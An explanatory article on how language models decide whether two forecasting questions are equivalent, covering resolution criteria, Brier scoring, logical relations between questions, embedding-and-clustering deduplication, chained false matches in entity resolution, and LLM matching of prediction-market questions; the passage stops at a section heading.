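# How language models judge whether two forecasting questions are the same, and how to audit their errors

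## What makes two forecasting questions the same question?

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that people can agree on the answer afterwards. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets publish thousands of these questions, forecasters assign probabilities to them, and once the answers are known, anyone can check who forecast well. Researchers also use the questions to test how well AI systems forecast. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the work of writing questions, removing duplicates, matching questions between platforms and looking up answers. All of these jobs require judgments about meaning, most often about whether two differently worded questions are the same.

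### The parts of a question

A typical question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a title, a background section and resolution criteria. The criteria determine which outcomes count as YES. They define the terms, name a source, set a deadline and ideally explain how to resolve awkward cases. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and they take precedence if the background conflicts with them. The title has no authority of its own, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to make it match the criteria. Two questions with identical titles are therefore different questions if their criteria count different outcomes as YES.

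Besides the deadline in its criteria, a question has an open date, a close date (after which nobody can change a forecast) and a listed resolution date, which is often a guess and is not binding. Software that compares listed resolution dates may therefore be comparing guesses. The start of the period a question covers also matters. One Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would implement a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so, which the question's author didn't know, and the question resolved as ambiguous. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions and then has a model check each one for gaps such as an undefined term, a date without a year or time zone, or a threshold that could mean either "at least" or "more than".

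When a question is due, a resolver, which may be an administrator, a committee or a language model, decides whether the result is YES, NO or neither. Metaculus calls a question ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annulled when the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to count them. It doesn't score either kind, so both can be called annulments. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate at Metaculus at about 8% of questions, and estimate about 4% for their own system.

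### Scoring, and why it takes so many questions

The usual score for YES/NO questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome Y, with YES coded as 1 and NO as 0:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He summed over both classes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. His ten worked forecasts score 0.19 on his scale and 0.095 on the modern scale.

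Brier wanted a score that would encourage forecasters to report the probabilities they believed. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and it can hide small differences in skill. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% expects 0.22, yet the worse forecaster gets the better score on any single question three times in ten. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Bosse and colleagues automated question writing because comparing forecasters takes so many questions. On their 1,499 questions, two 2025 models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, scored 0.134 and 0.149. Duplicates don't increase the number of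 independent questions, even when they look different.

### YES-regions

An exact definition of when two questions are the same starts with a list of every way the world could go, detailed enough that each item settles the answer to both. The items under which a question resolves YES form its YES-region. The term comes from *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026), where it was needed to compare bets on different prediction markets. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats each forecast event as a subset of the possible outcomes.

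A question has a sharp YES-region only if its criteria determine an answer for every outcome. One of the checks for this that Metaculus recommends to question authors is Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which requires that a clairvoyant given the question could say definitively whether the criteria came true. Many real questions fail this test in edge cases, and then two careful readers can infer different YES-regions from the same text.

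Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have four combinations of answers. The relation between the questions depends on which combinations can never occur.

| Relation | Impossible answers (A/B) | What it requires of the probabilities a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | YES/NO and NO/YES | a = b |
| A is a subset of B | YES/NO | a ≤ b |
| Opposite | YES/YES and NO/NO | a + b = 1 |
| Competing | YES/YES | a + b ≤ 1 |
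| Covering | NO/NO | a + b ≥ 1 |
| Partial overlap | none | no fixed rule |

The scheme predates automated forecasting and goes back to *An extended model of natural logic*, in which MacCartney and Manning model which inferences between sentences are valid. *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (2014) illustrates the relations with pairs of words: couch and sofa are equivalent, turtle is a subset of reptile, able and unable are opposites, and turtle and warthog are mutually exclusive but not opposites, since many things are neither.

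Two questions are statistically independent if the answer to one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. This depends on probabilities, so it can't be determined from the regions alone. Gebele and Matthes use "independent" far more loosely, for any pair with no equivalence or subset relation. Their usage groups exact opposites with unrelated questions, even though a trader could use an opposite just as well as an equivalent by swapping sides.

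Questions A and B are equivalent if everything in A's region lies in B's and everything in B's lies in A's. One statement entails another if its truth guarantees the other's, so YES to A must entail YES to B, and YES to B must entail YES to A. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) writes a paraphrase as "P if and only if Q" and a mere consequence as "P implies Q". A judge who checks only one direction will accept every subset as a match. Equivalence is also harder to prove than to disprove, because a single possible outcome with different answers disproves it, while proving it means going through all the outcomes, or at least all that anyone can think of.

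Two questions with the same YES-region can still resolve differently if the resolver annuls one where the other resolves NO. Gebele and Matthes allow only YES and NO in their formal model, but they list exception rules, along with source and cutoff time, among the ways nearly identical markets differ.

### One question and six relatives

Suppose the question "Will the central bank cut its policy rate by 30 June?" opens on 1 March, when the rate is 4.00%. It resolves YES if, after the question opens and no later than 30 June, the bank announces on its website a decision to lower the rate by any amount. Assume also that the rate changes only through decisions announced this way, which take effect at once. The related questions in the table use the same source and definitions except where noted.

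| Second question | Relation to the June question | An outcome that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bank lower its benchmark interest rate on or before 30 June? | Equivalent | None |
| Will the bank cut its policy rate by 30 September? | The June question is a subset of it | The first cut comes in July |
| Will the bank cut its policy rate by at least half a percentage point by 30 June? | Subset of the June question | One quarter-point cut |
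| Will a named news agency report a cut by 30 June? | Partial overlap | The bank cuts late on 30 June and the agency reports it on 1 July |
| Will the rate on 30 June be at or above today's? | Covering | A cut in April, reversed in June: both YES |
| Will the bank leave its rate unchanged through 30 June? | Competing | The bank only raises the rate: both NO |

The questions in the first row would no longer be equivalent if "on or before" were changed to "before" in one of them, because a cut announced on 30 June would then give them different answers. In the news agency row, equivalence depends on why the question names the source. Metaculus points out that some questions track what a particular organisation publishes, while others name a source only as a stand-in for the truth. If the agency is just a convenient place to look up what the bank did, the questions may be equivalent. If the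 report itself is the event, a mistaken report of a cut resolves the question YES even if there was no cut.

The questions in the fifth row are easy to mistake for exact opposites, because "at or above today's" sounds like the negation of "cut". The June question is about whether the bank cuts at any time in four months, while the other is about the level on one day. Both resolve YES if the bank cuts and then reverses the cut by that day. They can't both resolve NO, because the rate can't end below 4.00% without a cut. The two probabilities must therefore sum to at least 1, and the excess over 1 is the probability that both resolve YES. A forecaster who says 60% and 50% is coherent if they see a 10% chance of that. Someone who took the questions for opposites would call the same numbers a contradiction, and Paleka and colleagues fail a forecaster on their negation check at about this total,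 110%. The exact opposite of the June question would be "Will the bank get through 30 June without cutting its policy rate?", under the same criteria.

### Same answer in every outcome, or same answer this time

Suppose the bank cuts by half a point on 12 June, the agency reports it within the hour, and the bank makes no other change before October. The June question and the first four questions in the table resolve YES, and the last two resolve NO. Someone who compared only the final answers would count four questions as equivalent to the June question and two as its opposites, but only one is equivalent and none are opposites.

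The fact that two questions resolved the same way is generally weak evidence that they are equivalent, because most questions resolve NO. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, 29% resolved YES and 71% NO. At those rates, two independent questions would resolve the same way about 58% of the time. If two questions resolve differently, they are not equivalent, unless a resolver made a mistake.

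In the 2024 US presidential election, the prediction market Polymarket settled its Trump contract on the media networks' calls, while Kalshi settled its contract on the inauguration. Both paid out YES. Gebele and Matthes still class the pair as a subset, because networks could call the race for a candidate who never takes office. They concede in a footnote that this is a simplification. A candidate whom the networks declare the loser could conceivably still be inaugurated, so strictly the contracts partially overlap. When they rechecked the criteria and any available outcomes for the pairs they had labelled equivalent, they found one exception, a pair of markets on New York's highest temperature. One used the weather station in Central Park and the other used the station at LaGuardia Airport. Outcomes can reveal such a difference only on days when the two readings are far enough apart to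 resolve the markets differently.

### Where automated systems make the judgment

LLM-based systems compare questions, or check evidence against them, at four points:

1. Removing duplicates from a set of questions, so that one event doesn't count several times in a score.
2. Matching questions across platforms, in order to compare prices or forecasts for the same event.
3. Generating reworded or negated versions of a question, in order to test whether a forecaster's answers hang together. Paleka and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both have one model write the variants and a further model call check them.
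4. Deciding whether evidence meets the resolution criteria. Here the comparison is between a report and a question, and the report has to entail the answer. "The bank cut its rate on 12 June" entails YES. "The governor hinted at a cut" doesn't, and "the rate stood at 4.00% on 1 July" doesn't entail NO, since the bank may have cut and reversed.

The instructions that models receive are often looser than the definitions above. The formal definition in Gebele and Matthes requires the same answer in every possible state, but their validation prompt covers only "all realistic scenarios" and excludes contrived edge cases. The model has to decide whether a cut reversed within four months is contrived. A prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on the points that a forecasting problem depends on, counts two questions as equivalent if resolving one would necessarily resolve the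 other, ignoring differences in specificity and swapped answer labels. Under that rule, a question matches its exact opposite, and a question about a half-point cut quite possibly matches one about a cut.

Treating a question and its exact opposite as the same may be fine for some purposes. In a benchmark, the two are as redundant as a pair of paraphrases, so it makes sense to remove one. But copying the correct answer from one to the other would give the second question the wrong answer.

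### Three kinds of error

A model can mistake two different questions for the same question (a false merge) or two equivalent questions for different ones (a missed match). The causes of these errors fall into three groups.

A judge makes a paraphrase error when the wording of two questions misleads it about their meaning. It may treat two questions as different because one says "lower its benchmark interest rate" and the other says "cut its policy rate". It may also treat "Will the central bank cut its forecast for the policy rate by 30 June?" as the same as the original question because they share nearly all their words, even though the new question is about the bank's forecast and not the rate itself.

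A judge makes a polarity error when it mistakes a question for its opposite, or when it treats two questions that merely compete as exact negations of each other. For example, it might treat "leave its rate unchanged" as the negation of "cut its rate", overlooking the possibility of a rise.

In a scope error, the judge overlooks a difference in deadline, threshold, place, source or exception, for example by treating a September deadline as a June one, or a half-point cut as equivalent to any cut. Scope errors usually produce false merges, because the texts are similar and the answers often agree. The "at or above today's" question has features of two groups. The judge overlooks a difference in timing, which is a matter of scope, and wrongly treats one question as the negation of the other. This counts as a polarity error because the mistaken verdict is "opposite".

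## How do automated systems remove duplicate questions?

Systems that write forecasting questions from news articles tend to produce several questions about the same event, because newspapers run several articles about it. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, built one of the better documented systems meant to remove these duplicates and described it in January 2026.

### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

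The system starts with seeds, which are texts that supply a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 seeds. Of these, 1,800 were news articles from GDELT, a project that tracks world news, 200 were articles from Media Cloud, another news collection, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies. For each seed, an AI agent with web search proposed up to seven rough questions. A second agent turned each rough question into a full one with resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 drafts.

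Separate agents, called verifiers, then each judged one aspect of a draft. Three of them rated its quality, its lack of ambiguity and whether another agent could resolve it automatically, and a draft needed the top rating on all three to pass. A fourth made a quick forecast so that the system could drop questions with near-certain answers, but there were so few of these that Bosse and colleagues kept them. In all, 1,793 drafts passed. Removing duplicates discarded 294 of them, about one in six, and left 1,499.

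The pipeline is prone to producing near-duplicates as well as exact duplicates. The first agent works on one seed at a time, without access to the ideas it used for other seeds, so it can repeat them even though its instructions call for independent questions. The second agent has instructions to adjust numerical thresholds until the outcome is as uncertain as possible. Two drafts that began as the same idea can end up with slightly different thresholds or dates, which makes them strictly different questions.

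### Embeddings and clusters

With 1,793 questions, there are about 1.6 million pairs to compare. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having a leading model compare database records at about $450 per million pairs. At that rate, comparing every pair of questions would cost roughly $720, and probably several times that for texts as long as forecasting questions. Although this is feasible, most systems first reduce the number of pairs, usually with embeddings.

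An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The model that produces the embeddings has learned to point texts on similar subjects in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how well two arrows, u and v, line up:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Bosse and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and a cut-off of 0.85, or an angle of about 32 degrees.

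They embedded each question's title and description but not its resolution criteria. Two questions with the same title and different criteria can therefore look identical at this stage, which does no harm if the next step catches the difference. The more serious risk is that two equivalent questions have such different titles and descriptions that they fall below the cut-off, because no later step compares them. Pavani and colleagues make the same point about databases, where adjusting the final judge can't recover a pair that the search never found. A cut-off also doesn't carry over from one method to another. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated web pages, also uses 0.85, but its figure measures overlap between short strings of letters, and a reworded question could easily fall below it.

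The system then groups the questions with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. It counts each question's neighbours within the cut-off. Questions with enough neighbours become cores, and cores within the cut-off of each other share a cluster. Other questions within the cut-off of a core join its cluster, and DBSCAN labels the rest as noise. Bosse and colleagues don't report how many neighbours they required. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, is five, counting the question itself. At that setting, two duplicates with no other close neighbours would count as noise, and no model would check them. At a setting of two, any two questions within the cut-off of each other end up in the same cluster.

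Questions in the same cluster may not be very similar to each other, so a cluster is only a list of possible duplicates. If A and B have a similarity of 0.85, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.85² − 1, or about 0.45. The central bank questions from the previous section would probably all be in one cluster, despite their different deadlines and sizes of cut.

### What counts as the same thing?

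The last step is a yes-or-no check by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It receives the titles, descriptions and resolution criteria of two questions from the same cluster. Its one-sentence instruction is to decide whether the two are duplicates, "asking the same thing in different ways". The prompt in the paper's appendix is filled in with two word-for-word identical questions about whether Joe Rogan's podcast will top Spotify's chart on 31 March 2025.

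The prompt doesn't define "the same thing" by how the questions resolve. A model could treat a question about a half-point rate cut as the same as one about any cut, or as different, and still follow the prompt. The same is true of two questions that differ only in having a June or a September deadline. A model could also reasonably decide that a question and its exact opposite ask the same thing. The descriptions of the step vary too. According to the paper, Haiku looked for "true duplicates", while FutureSearch's own summary, *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, says that the step removes "near-duplicates".

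How many of the 294 deletions were mistakes depends on which of these the system was supposed to do. Deleting the September question because the June one exists is a false merge under the strict definition, but it may be sensible for a benchmark that needs independent questions.

Several benchmarks in other fields define duplicates explicitly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tests how well models recall facts, uses much the same method as FutureSearch to keep training questions out of the test set. It retrieves up to ten similar training questions for each test question, keeps those with a similarity above 0.8, and has Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decide whether any of them targets the same fact. Questions about the same person but a different relation count as distinct, and so do questions about different people, even when the answers match. The prompt in *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of software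 bugs, defines two bug reports as duplicates only if they describe the same defect, so that a single fix resolves both. It also includes a warning to the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that two different bugs can have identical code excerpts.

A forecasting prompt could likewise instruct the model to treat two questions as the same only if they would resolve YES in exactly the same outcomes. It could add that nearly identical wording is weak evidence of a match when the deadline, threshold or source differs.

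A judge can also choose from more than two answers. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, has its judge label records as duplicate, conflicting, related or unrelated. "Related" covers records that share a subject but each contain something the other lacks. A judge that can only answer yes or no has no label that fits the June and September questions well.

A stricter definition of a duplicate isn't always better, though. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes exam-style questions from textbook chapters. Under its instructions, two questions are duplicates if the same mental steps solve both, even when the numbers and the story differ. That rule makes sense for an exam, but a forecasting benchmark that used it could keep only one question about whether a central bank will cut its rate, across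 all central banks. The system also shows the question writer the questions already accepted from a chapter and asks it not to repeat them, which FutureSearch's seed-by-seed process doesn't do.

### The spot check

Bosse and colleagues tested the result by sorting the 1,499 surviving questions into 12 topics and drawing 15 random pairs from each topic. GPT-5.2 then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 4. A 1 meant that the questions shared no entities or events, a 2 that they overlapped but asked about different things, a 3 that they differed only in details such as dates or thresholds, and a 4 that they were duplicates. Of the 180 pairs, 126 were rated 1, 50 were rated 2, four were rated 3 and none were rated 4, for a mean of 1.32. Pairs about court cases averaged 1.00, and pairs about the COP30 climate negotiations averaged 1.93. Bosse and colleagues treat the absence of duplicates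 as validation of the process.

The check provides only weak evidence about missed matches among the remaining questions, since the largest topic alone contains 56,616 possible pairs. It can't detect false merges because the sample excluded the 294 discarded questions. If Haiku had wrongly discarded 100 distinct questions, the average similarity of the remaining ones might well have fallen, making the result look more reassuring.

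The spot check is also only partly independent of the deduplication step. Bosse and colleagues point out that it used a different model and clustering algorithm. But its topics came from the same embedding model, text-embedding-3-large. If that model places two differently worded duplicates far apart, the original clustering misses them, and they are also more likely to be put in different topics, where the spot check can't find them.

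The scale measures overlap in wording and subject, which isn't quite the right measure for a benchmark. The paper's examples of surviving questions include two about New Glenn, a Blue Origin rocket. One asks whether it will lift off on a second orbital mission between 15 October and 31 December 2025, and the other asks whether it will launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission in the same period. The questions are not equivalent, because the second flight could have carried something else. It did carry ESCAPADE, so one launch in November resolved both questions YES. A strict duplicate check should keep both, but they add much less information than two unrelated questions would.

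### How other question sets handle duplicates

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that continually adds new questions. The question bank it describes has 2,060 questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and 4,375 generated from databases. A nightly process drops invalid, low-quality and resolved questions, and the benchmark then samples evenly across sources and, as far as possible, subjects. The paper doesn't mention comparing questions with each other in these steps, so the same election could enter through Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold. Sampling evenly across sources doesn't prevent this. Half of the 500 questions in each round still came from four such platforms in August 2026, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026).

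ForecastBench contains deliberate near-duplicates. Forecasters make up to eight forecasts on each database question, with horizons from a week to ten years. The repeats are labelled, so anyone analysing the scores can see which forecasts come from the same question.

Some systems check only identifiers. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) collects prediction markets by domain and skips any market whose identifier it has already seen in any domain. This reliably avoids counting the same market twice, but it doesn't detect when two different markets cover the same event.

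Prometheus, the question-writing part of the forecasting system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses the most elaborate identifiers. It generates questions from 125 websites every day and records each draft as a structured entry with the underlying event, the outcome in question (such as the winner of a match or the total score), the answer format, the creation time and the forecast deadline. It builds an identifier from these fields and drops any draft whose identifier is already in the question bank. Within a batch, it compares the fields of drafts that appear to be versions of one question. It keeps one draft if the fields agree, regardless of wording, and discards the whole group if they disagree. It also allows at most two questions per event, which limits near-duplicates without checking whether they are equivalent.

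This makes it much harder to overlook a deadline, because two questions with different deadlines get different identifiers. But the system still has to judge equivalence when it decides which event and outcome a draft is about. That is easy for a football match from a public fixture list. Prometheus also has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write drafts about developing news stories, and if two of those drafts describe one event in different terms, their identifiers may not match. The identifier also has no separate field for the resolution source, so the two New York temperature markets from the previous section would get the same identifier unless the system recorded the weather station as part of the event or outcome.

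*MemToC* (2026), a benchmark for cases where a model's memory conflicts with its tools, groups related questions instead of deleting any. Of its 605 candidate questions, 412 belonged to a group of at least two, and two people settled the 58 unclear cases by hand. The statistical analysis then uses the groups to identify which questions aren't independent. Researchers can change a grouping if it's wrong, but they can't recover a deleted question unless someone kept a copy. *Cookie-Bench* deletes duplicates, but its software saves a file of every merge so that people can look for accidental ones.

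### From pairs to groups

A model that compares questions two at a time produces a list of matching pairs, which the system must then turn into groups. Usually, the system links every matching pair and treats all questions connected by a chain of links as one group. If A matches B and B matches C, then A, B and C form a group, even if the model never compared A with C.

True equivalence is transitive, so if A has the same YES-region as B, and B the same as C, then A and C are also equivalent. Judgments of equivalence aren't transitive, because some of them are wrong. If the instructions allow small differences, the chain can fail even when every individual judgment is correct. A question about a cut by 30 June may be close enough to one with a deadline of 15 July, which is close enough to one with a deadline of 31 July, and so on until the June question is linked to one with a December deadline.

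When a system chains matches, one false match can create many wrong pairs. Suppose two groups each contain five equivalent questions, which makes ten correct pairs per group. A single false match between the groups joins them and adds 5 × 5 = 25 wrong pairs, so more than half of the 45 pairs in the combined group are wrong. A system that keeps one question per group loses one distinct question, but a system that copies answers or compares prices within the group can go wrong on all 25 pairs. Bosse and colleagues don't explain how they turned Haiku's verdicts into deletions, so it isn't clear whether their system chains matches.

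Database researchers have worked on this problem for decades as entity resolution, the task of deciding which records describe the same person, company or place. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) traces warnings about chained false matches back to work that predates language models. In an example from Pavani and colleagues, one record describes a Sakura Sushi in Portland and another a Sakura Sushi in Seattle, each with an address and phone number. A third record contains only the name. It contradicts neither of the others, so a matcher links it to both and merges the two restaurants. A question titled "Will the central bank cut its policy rate?", with a deadline that appears only in criteria the matcher isn't given, could link the June and September questions in the same way.

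Pavani and colleagues measured the effect on six datasets. They had a language model label example pairs, trained smaller, cheaper matchers on the labels, and compared three ways of forming groups. The simplest joins each record only to its best match, without chaining. The second uses full chaining. The third, verified merging, starts from the unchained groups and combines two of them only after further comparisons. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of merged pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of true pairs found) and have a maximum of 1.

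| Dataset (number of records) | Precision, no chaining | F1, no chaining | F1, chaining | F1, verified merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (864) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora, publications (1,879) | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Settlements (3,054) | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar, publications (66,879) | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz, music (193,750) | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
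| NCV (5 million) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining greatly improved results on Cora, where it recovered true matches that the simplest method had missed. On the two largest datasets, it merged so many unrelated records that the scores fell to almost zero. It also lowered the score on the settlement data by joining similar but distinct places, even though precision without chaining was 0.994. That result is a counterexample to Pavani and colleagues' conclusion that chaining is safe if precision without it is above 0.9. Forecasting questions on one topic are probably more like those settlements than like restaurants with full addresses.

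### Stopping the spread

Verified merging requires more evidence before combining two groups. The system picks up to three typical records from each group, compares every record from one side with every record from the other, and blocks the merge if any comparison fails. To wrongly merge the two groups of five questions, the matcher would have to get up to nine further comparisons wrong in addition to the first false link. This protects well against random errors but much less against systematic ones. If a model habitually overlooks deadlines, and one group has a June deadline and the other a September one, it may judge all nine comparisons to be matches.

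Fixed rules are a better defence against that kind of error. Pavani and colleagues forbid a match when both records contain an identifier, such as a phone number, and the two values clearly differ. Together with a stricter cut-off for records with few details, this raised the purity of the restaurant groups, a measure of how far each group contains only one restaurant, from 52% to 84%. A question set could forbid merges between questions with different deadlines, thresholds or named sources. The software would have to extract those details accurately and recognise that "by 30 June" and "before 1 July" mean the same thing in the same time zone.

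Contradictions between verdicts can also reveal errors. If a model labels A and B as a match, B and C as a match, but A and C as different, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong. *TransClean* (2025) searches for false matches by checking whether a matcher accepts the matches implied by its own earlier verdicts, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Like verified merging, though, it can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as always ignoring deadlines.

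Some systems show the model a whole group at once instead of one pair at a time. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025), which builds knowledge bases for chatbots, clusters question-and-answer pairs with DBSCAN, much as FutureSearch does, but then gives each full cluster to a language model to condense. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explores having the model sort a batch of records directly into groups, so there are no pairwise matches to chain together within the batch.

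False matches can also become more likely as a group grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested models on records of companies that supply public bodies in France. For each of 266 legal entities, a model was given between one and sixteen correct records and had to decide whether a further record belonged with them. Some of the further records came from a different entity with a similar name. As the group grew from one record to sixteen, the rate of false matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, and by 24.0 and 22.0 points in two Claude models. The models became slightly better at ranking true matches above false ones, but they also became much more likely to answer yes. Each false merge therefore makes the next one more likely, because it enlarges the group.

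The effect disappeared when a single record was enough to identify the entity. Complete resolution criteria should also be enough to identify a question, so a model given them may be less susceptible to the effect than one given only titles. When the models sorted whole batches instead of adding records one by one, they made the opposite mistake and kept apart records that belonged together.

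## How accurately do models match questions across prediction markets?

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a question resolves YES, or $1 if it resolves NO. Someone who finds the same question on two platforms can buy YES on one and NO on the other, and collect $1 however it resolves. If the two contracts together cost less than $1, the difference is a guaranteed profit, known as arbitrage. The profit is guaranteed only if the questions are equivalent, so researchers who study arbitrage have had to test how well language models match questions.

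Two of these studies had different aims, and their figures have different denominators, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Gebele and Matthes matched questions across ten platforms and report a false-positive rate below 2%. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) had a model look for linked markets on Polymarket alone, and accepted only 13 of the 374 pairs that passed their automated checks.

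### Matching 102,275 events

Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events that the ten platforms had listed between 2018 and August 2025. An event could be a single yes-or-no question or a set of possible outcomes, such as the candidates in an election. They left out sports and play-money platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. Comparing every event with every other would have taken about 5 billion comparisons, so they narrowed the field in four steps:

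1. Filtering: a language model assigned each event to one of 20 categories. Two events remained candidates only if they were in the same category, on different platforms and open at overlapping times. This typically left about 10,000 candidates per event.
2. Retrieval: an embedding model found the 20 candidates closest to each event, based on titles, descriptions, outcomes and whatever resolution details were available.
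3. Screening: a language model received an event with its candidates and listed those that looked equivalent or like subsets.
4. Validation: a language model compared each remaining candidate with a reference event, using one prompt for equivalence and another for subsets.

About 6% of the events had at least one match. The pipeline found 6,709 equivalence relations, in 1,501 groups, and 6,421 subset relations. Every member of an equivalence group is linked to every other member. The validation prompt compares candidates with one reference event, so some linked pairs may never have been compared directly.

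According to Gebele and Matthes, the filter kept 100% of the true relations and retrieval kept 99.9%. Measuring this requires a list of true relations compiled independently of the pipeline, which the paper doesn't describe. If the list contains only relations the pipeline found, they all passed the filter by definition. A market on whether a court will strike down a tariff could reasonably go under law, government or economics. If two platforms' versions landed in different categories, no later step would compare them and nobody would count the missed match. Gebele and Matthes say the remaining errors are mostly missed matches, but they give no overall recall.

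The whole exercise used around 200 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 2,000 per event. Those 2,000 had to cover the category prompt, the event's own text, its 20 candidates and any validation, which leaves fewer than 100 tokens for each text. Many markets' resolution criteria are longer than that, so unless the total is a considerable underestimate, the screening step must have worked from rather short descriptions.

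The two prompts also set different standards. The screening prompt uses the strict definition of equivalence. The validation prompt has a "benefit of the doubt" rule, which tells the model to assume standard conventions when details are missing. It also tells the model to ignore "alternate but standard data sources". A model that follows this instruction could easily accept the New York temperature markets as equivalent, even though they use different weather stations. The validation prompt also counts a yes-or-no market as equivalent to a multi-outcome market if one of the outcomes corresponds to YES. This makes sense for traders, who can buy that one outcome, but the two listings as a whole are not the same question.

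### What the human check measured

Gebele and Matthes checked the results on two samples of 1,000 pairs, each annotated by one person. The first sample reflected the natural mix of candidates, nearly all of them unrelated, and agreement was "effectively perfect". They point out in a footnote that this mainly shows the pipeline wasn't producing spurious matches. The second sample came from the verification stage, where the decisions are harder, and they report a kappa of 0.94 for it.

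Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. If both raters call half the pairs matches, pₑ is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.94 means 97% agreement, or 30 disagreements in 1,000 pairs. If both call a tenth of the pairs matches, pₑ is 0.82 and the same kappa means about 99% agreement, or about 11 disagreements in 1,000. The paper doesn't report the mix of labels, so the number of disagreements is unknown.

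Kappa also requires two raters, and Gebele and Matthes mention only one annotator per sample. The other rater was presumably the pipeline. In that case, 0.94 means that the model and one person usually agreed, which is useful to know, but both could still be wrong. They both misclassified the New York temperature markets, for example, and kappa counts that shared mistake as agreement. A second annotator would have shown how often careful people disagree about these pairs, which limits how accurate any model could be shown to be.

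### 46,360 pairs of election markets

Saguillo and colleagues studied markets that Polymarket resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Their main test covered the political markets with an end date of 5 November 2024, the day of the US election. Of these, 128 had several outcomes, exactly one of which should come true, and 177 had a single yes-or-no question. The 305 markets form 46,360 pairs.

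The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it the questions from both markets as one list, without their resolution criteria, and asked for every combination of true and false answers that could occur, rather than whether the markets matched. Two unrelated markets, one with two outcomes and the other with six, allow 12 combinations. If the first is about which party wins a state and the second about the winning party and margin, only six are possible, because a Democratic win rules out all the Republican margins and vice versa. Fewer combinations than unrelated markets would allow therefore mean that the markets are dependent.

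In a trial on each of the 128 multi-outcome markets separately, the correct output was one combination per outcome. The model returned this for 101 of them. The paper reports 81.45%, which excludes four markets where the model returned no valid output; counting those as failures gives 78.9%. Because the model struggled with long lists, the researchers reduced each larger market in the main test to its four most heavily traded outcomes and a fifth covering everything else.

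| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No valid output | 353 |
| Output failed the consistency checks | 4,374 |
| Independent | 40,057 |
| Dependent | 1,576 |
| Of the dependent pairs, passed a further logical check | 374 |
| Of those, accepted after manual review | 13 |

Among other things, the consistency checks required exactly one outcome of each market to be true in every combination. For the further logical check, a program searched the model's combinations for the relation needed for arbitrage.

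A second run on 2,267 pairs outside the election group flagged one pair as dependent, but the researchers rejected it. Both markets were about the number of named storms. One had "less than 16" as an outcome and the other had "more than 14". Both would be true with exactly 15 storms, so no set of outcomes in the first market corresponds exactly to a set in the second.

### Why the researchers rejected so many pairs

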